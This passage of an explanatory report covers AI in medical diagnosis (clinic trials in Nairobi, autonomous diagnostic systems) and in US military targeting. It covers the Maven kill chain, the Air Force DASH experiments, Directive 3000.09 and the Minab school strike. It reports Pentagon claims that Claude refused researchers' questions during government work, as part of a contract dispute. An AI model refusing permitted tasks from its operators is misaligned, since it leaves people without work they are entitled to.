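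The share of correct first-choice diagnoses rose from 22.2 to 33.3 per cent among physicians using the software, and from 23.3 to 35.0 per cent among those using ordinary search. Without the search group for comparison, the software would have seemed to improve accuracy by half. But physicians using the software took 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 for those using search.

Yesil Science's reading of this as a warning about quick and confident mistakes seems too harsh, since the slower group made just as many mistakes and a doctor who saves nearly two minutes can spend them on the patient. The result is still a reason not to buy such software as a safeguard against missed diagnoses. Hospitals also cannot assume it will save time elsewhere. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies that measured time and found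 an average difference of 0.4 minutes, with a margin of error of more than four minutes either way. It also found that documentation improved overall, while factual error rates stayed at around 26 to 36 per cent.

Other trials have found gains in accuracy. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75 per cent of consultations with AI assistance and 65 per cent of those without it.

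Liu and colleagues combined 52 studies of clinicians working with AI, the broadest analysis for medicine. According to Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, an opinion article by the physician Rajiva Gupta, clinicians with AI performed seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the teams outperformed both the clinician and the AI working alone. That fits the general pattern in the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* adds that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case on to the other. Everett and colleagues' results offer some support for this. Their AI-first physicians scored about 9 per cent higher than the AI-second group on the final diagnosis and next steps, though not significantly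 higher overall.

### A safety net in Nairobi

In a written case, someone has already interviewed the patient and selected the relevant details. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, tested a language model during live patient visits. Most Penda patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship and treat conditions ranging from coughs to chronic disease.

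*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes Penda's tool, AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes. Each time the clinician finishes a field, such as the complaint, the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes so far to the model, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green shows only a tick. Yellow shows a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a window that she must acknowledge before continuing, though she can still leave her decision unchanged.

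An earlier version of the tool gave advice only when the clinician pressed a button, and clinicians used it in about 60 per cent of visits. Penda then had to decide when the tool should interrupt. Its staff considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and felt awkward about taking it back. They made missing vital signs a red alert but tolerated gaps in the patient's history, because clinicians start to ignore a tool that raises too many alerts.

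From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covers 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians graded the notes from 5,666 of those visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

| Type of error | Reduction in first month | Reduction in main period |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 17% | 32% |
| Ordering tests | 14% | 10% |
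| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

In the main period, that amounts to one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

The software also ran invisibly for the clinicians without the tool, so Penda could compare how often each group finished a visit with a red alert unresolved. In the first month the two rates were about the same, at 35 to 40 per cent. Engineers then made the tool faster, and managers coached clinicians, discussed real cases where an alert had helped and showed each clinician how she compared with her colleagues. The rate fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 per cent among the rest. The margins of error for the two periods overlap, so the larger reductions in the table could partly be chance, but the change in how clinicians treated the alerts is hard to attribute to chance. A clinic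 that installed the same software without the coaching might see little benefit.

The clinicians may also have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45 to 35 per cent in the group with the tool but barely changed in the other group.

Sofi reports in *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* that the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Reviewers judged that two deaths during the study might have been prevented if someone had acted on the tool's alerts. In one case, the clinician had ignored several red alerts.

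The grading also has weaknesses. The panel saw only the notes, and a tool that prompts clinicians to fill gaps in their notes could raise the grades without changing the care. This may partly explain why history-taking improved most, but it is a less convincing explanation for the fall in wrong prescriptions. Physicians who graded the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study, chose the graders and helped to write the paper.

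### Better diagnoses without clearly better outcomes

Penda telephoned patients eight days after their visits to ask how they were. Among those who answered, 3.8 per cent of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60 per cent of patients gave no answer.

A second, randomised trial covered nearly 10,000 patient encounters at 16 Penda clinics. A Gates Foundation grant supported the trial, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in the summer of 2026. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports that six Kenyan family physicians judged diagnoses and treatment plans better when clinicians had the tool. Treatment failures, such as death or unresolved symptoms, were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but this difference was also not statistically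 significant.

Chance alone could produce a 23 per cent fall in treatment failures. In an invented example, each group has 5,000 patients, and treatment fails for 100 of those without the tool and 77 of those with it. If the tool did nothing, two groups of this size would still differ by up to about 26 failures in 95 trials out of 100, and a gap of 23 is within that range. Errors in diagnosis and treatment are far more common than treatment failures, so a trial of the same size can measure a change in them much more precisely. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference in treatment failures would take about 139,000 people, roughly 14 times as many as this trial covered.

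Errors can also fall without outcomes improving because many people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does. If a red alert stops a clinician from prescribing an antibiotic for a cold, the graders count one fewer error, but the patient would have recovered either way. The benefit is less antibiotic resistance, which mostly helps other people, years later. The patients who gain most directly are rare. WEMU describes a four-month-old boy with what looked like a cold, whose fast heart rate triggered a yellow alert. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, listened to his heart and heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a congenital defect. Njeri says she would have sent him home if there had been no alert.

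The Kenyan trial doesn't settle whether AI Consult helps patients. The best guess is a modest benefit, since both studies found somewhat fewer bad outcomes in the group with the tool. Jonathan Chen, who co-authored both American trials but took no part in the Kenyan one, praised it to WEMU for going beyond simulated tests.

### Systems that work alone

Other researchers have tested AI without a doctor involved. MIRA, from TUD Dresden, Heidelberg University and other institutions, is a language model with tools for working inside a simulated hospital record. According to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, MIRA can question the patient, order laboratory tests and scans, interpret the results, prescribe drugs and admit people to hospital. Its developers tested it on more than 500 past emergency cases, with a second AI program playing each patient based on the real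 record.

On 311 of these cases, MIRA reached the recorded diagnosis 87.8 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent for four specialists. Reviewers who didn't know whose recommendations they were reading found no dangerous drug interactions or wrong doses for patients with kidney disease. MIRA also identified every patient who needed admission.

*Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) describes a Harvard-led study with a similar result. OpenAI's o1-preview matched or surpassed well-trained physicians at emergency-room triage, recommending tests and managing cases. The Decoder reports a comparison of Google's system AMIE with 21 primary care physicians. Actors played 100 patients, each making several visits by text chat. Assessors rated AMIE's overall plan at the first visit appropriate in 95 per cent of cases, against 72 per cent for the physicians.

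These results make it hard to argue that doctors reason better than machines from the same text, but they are weaker evidence of how machines would perform in hospitals. The patients in the MIRA study all had one of eight kinds of disease, while patients in a real emergency department are not limited to such a list. MIRA did best on appendicitis, at 98.6 per cent, and worst on pneumonia, at 72.4 per cent. In *Lekarze kontra sztuczna inteligencja. Nowe systemy zaskoczyły skutecznością*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield points out that MIRA's advantage came mainly from diseases with clear test results. MIRA also ordered about twice as many blood tests as the doctors. Those tests were free in the simulation, but in a hospital they take money and time and produce false alarms.

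*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), which compares a rival system with MIRA, highlights problems with the records. The "correct" answer was the diagnosis recorded for the admission, which may reflect information nobody had when the patient arrived. Four specialists each worked on a different share of the 311 cases, so the human score depends heavily on those four people and which cases they got. The program playing the patient was also instructed to limit what it disclosed about the emergency department stay, though a ward doctor would know some of that information.

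A stored record is also limited to the results of tests that the hospital's doctors chose to order and the symptoms they thought worth writing down. A system that requests a scan nobody took will presumably get no result. Those doctors had therefore already done part of the diagnostic work before MIRA or the specialists began. Because both worked only from text, neither could examine the patient or notice how ill he looked.

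### Adviser, safety net or bounded autonomy

Most hospitals that use language models for diagnosis treat them as advisers that doctors can consult and overrule. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* defends this role and argues that the useful question is whether physicians with AI outperform physicians alone, since regulators require human oversight anyway. Theo Zanos, who heads the health AI division at Northwell Health, predicted at a meeting that Tanner covered that doctors who use AI will replace doctors who don't.

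Everett and colleagues' trial easily passes that test of augmentation, even though the model alone scored at least as well as physicians working with it. Goh and colleagues warn against using their result to argue for diagnosis without doctors, because clinicians had selected and summarised the information in every case.

Korom and colleagues argue for a safety net, which stays in the background unless it detects a likely error. This role has the best evidence from real care, although all of it comes from one company's clinics. It also suits a busy clinic because the clinician doesn't have to decide when to ask for help, and people are least likely to ask when they are confidently wrong. Its weakness is that it relies on the clinician's notes. If she never asks about chest pain, the model may prompt her to, but if she records the wrong answer, the model can't detect the mistake. A safety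 net also doesn't reduce her work, and in Nairobi it added more than three minutes to each visit.

Bounded autonomy goes further by delegating individual decisions to the software within set limits. In 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration cleared UpDoc, which tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. Gupta describes how a clinician sets the targets and limits in advance, and how the system can withhold advice or send the patient to get help. For example, the clinician might set a target for morning blood sugar and a maximum dose, and let the software raise the dose in small steps while the readings stay too high.

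Insulin dosing is a sensible place to try this because the output is a single number, the clinician can cap it, and blood sugar readings show within days whether the dose was right. A diagnosis is not a number that a clinician can cap, and a missed cancer may stay hidden for months. Success with insulin would therefore be little evidence for letting a system like MIRA run an emergency department, even one that scores higher than specialists on old records.

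Gupta wants autonomy to grow in stages, starting with low-risk administrative work and reaching clinical tasks only after tests and audits on local patients. He also warns India against giving AI-only care to people who can't afford a doctor. An alternative may be to keep the clinician and add AI software, as the Kenyan clinics did. According to WEMU, AI Consult cost 4 cents per patient, so a clinician with software need not cost much more than a clinician alone. The larger expense is probably the extra minutes of the clinician's time, which matter most where clinicians are scarce.

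## AI in military planning and targeting

In the Nairobi clinics, the clinician made the decision and the software checked it for mistakes. In American military headquarters, software often proposes a target and a way to strike it, and an officer is supposed to find the mistakes. The US armed forces used AI in this way more in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, than in any earlier conflict.

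### What Maven does at each step

The kill chain is the military sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The main American software for this work is the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone video with image-recognition software. In late 2024 the system gained a language model, Anthropic's Claude. Katrina Manson, who wrote a history of the project, says in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) that all US combatant commands now use the system. These headquarters run operations in a region or of a particular kind.

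*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the workflow, drawing partly on a talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

| Step | What Maven does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Combines radar, satellite and drone images and intercepted signals in one picture, and detects possible targets | Picks out a target to pursue |
| Nominate and rank | Lists targets of a given type in order of strategic importance | Chooses the type, such as radar stations or senior commanders |
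| Match | Identifies the unit best placed to strike | Selects the forces for the strike |
| Plan | Drafts courses of action, with the direction of attack and the munitions | Chooses one |
| Approve and strike | Passes on the plan | Reviews the target and gives the order |
| Assess | Reviews damage reports and produces a new target list within minutes | Reviews the new targets |

All of this is decision support up to the strike order. But Stanley described commanders choosing a target and the forces to strike it by clicking on a screen. Approving a complete package with a click is close to level 5 on the scale of Parasuraman et al., where the machine carries out its suggestion once a person agrees.

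Stanley called the change revolutionary because staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems. That was slow, but each transfer may also have given someone a chance to notice a detail that looked wrong. Maven also removed another stage by design. According to Manson, Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project day to day, wanted to bypass the separate intelligence staff and give AI directly to the people running operations.

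Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that humans make the decisions and AI is not making lethal ones. Lyngaas found in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the law makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the kill chain they may use AI. Hegseth's statement can therefore be true even if software has done every task in the table except giving the order.

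### Weapons that choose their own targets

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Maven is not an autonomous weapon, because it doesn't fire anything. An article on the defence policy site War on the Rocks describes automated air defences as the closest precedent for AI targeting, because they can complete an attack by themselves, though only within narrow limits that people set in advance.

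The American Patriot system shoots down missiles and aircraft. In one of its modes, it fires unless its crew intervenes, which is level 6 on the scale. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing all three airmen aboard. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile heading towards the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to act and little information beyond the system's own display.

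The crew has so little time and information that it probably makes little difference whether their job is to approve a launch or to veto one. The distinction between a human in the loop, who must approve an action, and a human on the loop, who can veto it, matters only if the person has some basis for disagreeing with the machine. This also applies to an officer who reviews Maven's targets.

### What the Air Force measured in 2025

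There is little public evidence on how well officers and planning software perform together. The US Air Force ran a series of experiments in 2025 called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In DASH 2, six companies and one Air Force team built tools to choose the best available weapon for an already identified target. In DASH 3, seven teams built tools to draft whole courses of action, such as how to conduct an airstrike or where to send aircraft whose base had been damaged.

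The results below come from two articles by Henley, of the Air Force's own public affairs staff. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* covers DASH 2, and *Human-machine teaming in battle management* covers DASH 3.

| | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken by software | Under 10 seconds | Under 1 minute |
| Quality of software's output | On a par with people's | 97% viable (best tool) |
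| Time taken by people | Not reported | About 19 minutes |
| Quality of people's output | The baseline | 48% viable |
| People and software together | No score reported | No score reported |

The gain in speed is too large to doubt, but the gain in quality is much harder to interpret, partly because the 97 per cent is the score of the best tool, picked after the results were in. Suppose seven tools are equally good and each produces a viable plan 85 per cent of the time. If each drafts 30 plans, the top scorer will reach about 93 per cent on average through luck alone. Such luck can't explain a gap of 49 points, but it means the winning tool would probably do somewhat worse in a second test. A fairer comparison would set the best tool against the best human crew, or the average tool against the average crew.

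Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiments, gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems and put the human planners under stress. Most of the planners had trained for air operations, but some problems concerned a drifting naval vessel or a strange electromagnetic signal. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The planners and the software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and the planners forgot parts of it.

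The company behind the best tool had also adjusted the briefing's spreadsheets and translated the written passages so that its software could process them. The tool's 97 per cent result is therefore partly the work of the people who prepared the data, and in a war somebody would have to prepare new data every day. The simulation did not include weather, so organisers announced airfield closures and delays manually. Ohlund said that drafting courses of action was one of 13 steps towards an executable plan, and that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

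In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. In one case, 70 per cent of a tool's recommendations were valid, and Henley reports that a single adjustment would have raised this to more than 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 90 of every 300 options would be invalid, and at 90 per cent, 30 would be. No officer could read them all in the time saved, so software would have to pick out a few, and the officer would depend on the software's ranking as well as its options.

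Henley writes that the final demonstrations in DASH 2 compared people alone with people using the software on speed, quantity and quality. Her article does not give scores for the teams using the software, and these are the most important missing figures because they would have shown whether it helped. For DASH 3, she gives the scores of people alone and of the best tool alone. If those figures held in practice, an officer who rewrote the tool's plans would usually make them worse, just as a chess player usually does by overruling a modern engine. The officer might still improve a plan by using knowledge that the briefing left out. Ashley Nguyen, a lieutenant who took part, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, which suggests that she expected to improve on them.

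### The case for speed

Erik Kurilla, the retired general who oversaw the 2025 bombing of Iran, argues that the difficulty of gathering and analysing data slowed US operations in Afghanistan in the late 2000s and early 2010s and limited how many targets forces could strike. He told an audience in 2026 that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had built a system that could handle over 1,000 targets a day. Central Command's current head, Admiral Brad Cooper, says that software which sifts data in seconds lets commanders decide faster than the enemy can react. For example, US forces could find and strike a missile battery before its crew can move it and fire again.

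Hegseth turned this argument into policy on 9 January in an AI strategy from the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon is now also known. He ordered the armed forces to become an "AI-first" fighting force and described military AI as a race won by speed. One of his seven leading projects, Agent Network, develops AI agents for work ranging "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". He wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements not set by statute.

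Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that a system doesn't do quite what its users intend. He gave no estimate of either risk. His claim could be true in a war against an equally fast opponent, but it is less obviously true against a much weaker one, when a commander can often safely wait another hour.

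The strategy's measures of progress also favour speed. Hegseth asked for figures on how quickly units deploy the software, cycle times, usage and effect on missions. He didn't ask how often the software is wrong or how often officers notice its errors. The 30-day target makes those questions harder to answer, because a finding about how well people work with one model may not hold for its replacement.

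### Whether approval amounts to control

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists concerns about accountability and the loss of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions. Witnesses told the commission that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The five witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon or its contractors, so the commission heard no witness from the other side respond to the objection.

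According to the War on the Rocks article, a thousand strikes in 24 hours leaves about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. The figure is a useful warning but a poor estimate of how long anyone spends, because it assumes that one person makes every decision in turn. If 20 teams worked in parallel, each would have almost 29 minutes per target. Planners can also study a fixed target, such as an airfield, months before a war. The average pace in Iran was also slower. By the White House's count, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

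Targets prepared long in advance have their own weakness, because the evidence for them can go out of date. The strike on a school in Minab, which the next section examines, may be an example. More time for review helps only if the reviewer checks information other than what produced the recommendation. An officer who spends half an hour studying the same outdated map the software used will probably reach the same conclusion.

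The War on the Rocks article argues that armies should redesign their form of review, because they can't keep the present one and also work at the speed AI allows. Under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. If a commander responsible for many deaths is secretly discussing a ceasefire and is about to leave a compound near an important cultural site, a strike might be lawful and still wreck the talks. The article argues that governments should agree now which judgements of this kind must stay with people.

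The article also proposes using a second AI system as a "red team", raising legal, ethical and strategic objections to each recommended strike while the officer considers it. This resembles the safety net in the Nairobi clinics. But if both systems draw on the same database, the second will not catch a target that is wrongly labelled there. Reading the objections also takes up some of the time that the first system saved. The article acknowledges this loss of time, along with what it calls a "triage trap", in which software determines which options a commander sees. A red team that criticises only the recommended strikes can't help with options the software left out.

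The proposal also requires systems that investigators can audit. After a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, reviewers reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. To review a strike planned with AI in the same way, they would need a record of how the software arrived at its list.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's main rule on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose current version dates from 2023. Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapons must go through realistic testing. They must also keep an attack within the time and area the commander intended, and if they can't, they must break it off or ask for further instructions. Operators must have controls they can readily understand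 and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before they enter service. The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from this extra review, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles or ships against attacks that come very fast or in large numbers. Patriot seems to be one of these. The exemption makes sense, since a crew can't consult anyone about a missile that will arrive in a minute, but it means that the kind of system that shot down the Tornado gets less scrutiny from senior officials.

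Neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version of the directive defines "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing the chance to clarify the term. The wording is vague for a practical reason, because a crew defending a ship and a staff planning a raid need different amounts of time. But the vagueness also makes the standard almost impossible to break. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop, but the text doesn't require a person to approve each attack. It sets out how officials can approve weapons that select and attack targets on their own.

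A larger gap is that the directive covers only weapons, so it doesn't apply to decision-support systems such as Maven, which recommends targets but doesn't attack them. When an officer orders a conventional strike on a target that Maven has ranked, the directive doesn't specify how long she must spend reviewing it or what evidence she must see. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, do cover such software, but their standard for staff is "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and "appropriate" is the same word that the directive leaves undefined.

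This division becomes harder to maintain when software that recommends targets feeds weapons that can find them. At a Senate hearing on 19 May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst said the Pentagon was combining such software and weapons at a pace the directive was not designed for. She also noted a request to raise the budget of the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, replied that the rules needed updating, citing adversaries' capabilities and lessons from Iran, and said he expected policies to change more often, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

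The 2023 text was still in force that month, and in July Tan (2026) argued for an update in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Critics and officials thus agree that the directive is out of date, although Human Rights Watch wants clearer limits and Michael wants rules that change as the weapons do. Hegseth could also weaken the directive without rewriting it. It is department policy rather than statute, so the Barrier Removal Board, which can waive non-statutory requirements, may be able to waive parts of it. His strategy lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers".

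### The dispute with Anthropic

Law and policy barely address AI in the kill chain, so a supplier's contract was one of the few places where a specific limit could appear. In his January strategy, Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services within 180 days. Anthropic, whose model Claude the Pentagon already used on classified networks, wanted exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, quote the company as saying that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons and would endanger soldiers and civilians, and that such surveillance violated fundamental rights.

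Anthropic's two stated exceptions did not cover decision support, so they would still have let US forces use Claude to list and rank targets for an officer to approve, as they did in Iran. The dispute is therefore about delegation and has little to do with how carefully an officer checks a list.

On 27 February 2026, the day before the war began, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would have the company designated a supply chain risk. The formal decision, made on 3 March under two laws, allows the Pentagon to bar Anthropic's products from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. By May the Pentagon had agreed with xAI, Google and six other companies to use their products on classified systems.

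The Pentagon argues that it can't depend on a model that might refuse to cooperate during an operation, when a refusal could cost lives. Its evidence, as summarised in Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would breach its terms of use. The concern is reasonable, since officers need to know in advance what a tool will do. But they can plan around a known contractual limit, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals.

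Two courts have reached opposite results under the two laws. In August a federal judge in Northern California found one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other by two votes to one. The California judge read the first law as requiring a bad motive on the supplier's part. The appeals court majority read the second as requiring only a reasonable belief that the product posed a risk. The appeals court didn't dispute that Anthropic had no bad motive, but the dissenting judge thought both laws required one.

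Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the Pentagon had announced its conclusion first and found the reasons afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). On 20 November the request was still pending and the designation remained in force. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

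## The Minab school strike and the evidence on civilian harm

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The US government has never publicly accepted responsibility. But *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that by 5 March an initial military investigation had found that US forces were likely responsible.

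The Pentagon's full inquiry began that month and remains unpublished. Most of what the public knows about it comes from officials who took part and spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, whose report the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Outsiders can't check the officials' accounts against the inquiry's text.

Death tolls also differ by source. Bloomberg counts at least 123 children among the dead. DeCamp (2026) reports in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* that the Minab prosecutor counted 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child.

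### How the school became a target

The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the American military had classified the whole site as a Guard facility. The table shows how that classification stayed in place until the strike, and the evidence for each step.

| When | What happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| By 2017 | Walls and new entrances separate the school from the base | Commercial satellite images |
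| 2018 | Painted walls, a football pitch and play markings are visible from above | Commercial satellite image |
| 2019 | An American analyst notices changes and records them in a system with no link to the main targeting database | Unnamed officials |
| 2025 | Hegseth dismantles most of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, and Central Command's shrinks from ten people to one | People with direct knowledge |
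| Late February 2026 | The site enters Maven with its old label and comes out as a recommended first-day target | People involved in the inquiry |
| Same period | Maven cuts much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes | People involved in the inquiry |
| Same period | Some Central Command staff expect Maven to flag stale intelligence | Officials; the reason for the expectation is unclear |
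| Before the strike | No civilian-harm specialist reviews the site | Officials |

The satellite images are the firmest evidence because anyone can buy them. They also seem to conflict with a New York Times report, cited in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, that targeting staff used seven-year-old imagery that didn't show the school. An image of that age would date from about 2019, when the walls and play markings were already there. The reported age may be wrong, or the school may have been in the picture and nobody recognised it. In the second case, a newer picture might not have helped unless someone was looking for signs of a school.

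The analyst's note was unlikely to reach the people who needed it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the main targeting database, MIDB, as a system from the 1980s that still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

It is less clear how much the speed of planning mattered. Preparing lists of proposed targets and judging how they fitted the operation's aims took minutes instead of hours. Staff could in principle have used the time saved to check the sites, but the officials said the order for an overwhelming first assault also shortened the time for finalising targets.

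American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. Whether Central Command used it for Minab is unknown. A civilian-harm review was also optional, though it had become routine. The review team maps where civilians are and looks for less dangerous ways to strike. The current and former officials quoted in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) didn't know whether such a team would have spotted the school, but they said the civilian-harm programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the past year.

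### Who or what was at fault

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites sources, including former military officials, who said the compound was probably on a list of fixed targets that people had compiled over decades. Human analysts missed the changes in the imagery and either missed or failed to record public information about the school, which even Iranian business listings mentioned. Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made this mistake, because it can search far more material than people can.

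This explains why the label was wrong. The mistake predates Maven's use in the war and could have led to the same strike without any AI. But Albergotti wrote in March, six months before Bloomberg's account, and much of his article describes how targeting normally works. It doesn't establish what staff did with this target. Software that could have found the school also offered no protection if nobody had used it to check for one.

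The officials who spoke to Bloomberg accept that the intelligence was out of date, but add that some staff relied too much on Maven. That could explain why nobody corrected such an easily disproved record in the last days of planning, since people have less reason to run a web search if they believe software has already looked for inconsistencies. The evidence for this is thin, though, because the officials' published remarks don't show that those staff handled the Minab file or would have checked it if they had relied on Maven less.

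Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality, but said staff often come to expect more of such tools than the contract promises. *Geneva's Empty KILLER ROBOT Mandate* (Banner and Backbone, 2026) reports that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, has called Bloomberg's account inaccurate.

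Maven may well have worked as designed, since software that treats database entries as true will rank a mislabelled school as readily as a real naval base. Even so, the design may still have been inadequate. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already found some. Such a check was therefore feasible, although nobody has shown that it would have caught the error at Minab. Central Command has also tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

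These explanations are compatible. People created the false record and failed to correct it, and Maven then helped turn it into a strike plan quickly. The New Indian Express article *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) rightly stresses that no available reporting shows an AI system deciding by itself to attack a school. Over-reliance on Maven is plausible but the least documented part of the account. The same error affected both staff and software on this target because they depended on the same database entry.

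### The UN finding and the American response

In September 2026 the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran examined two American strikes from the first day of the war. One hit the school in Minab, and the other scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes in Lamerd, killing 22 people. Hindustan Times reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission said American forces had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence".

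"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the report isn't binding. Its criticism holds whether or not AI caused the failure, because the attacker has to verify the target whatever tools it uses.

The Pentagon declined to comment on the report. A senior administration official told Bloomberg that the United States doesn't target civilians, but that doesn't rebut the finding, because an attack can be indiscriminate even if no one intends to hit civilians. President Trump had earlier blamed Iran without evidence, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). In July he said he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what happened.

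Officials told Bloomberg that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months. In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that the report would stay private until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. The report was still unreleased in late November. A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but that deadline would have little effect while the Pentagon says the inquiry isn't finished.

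### Somalia before and after Maven
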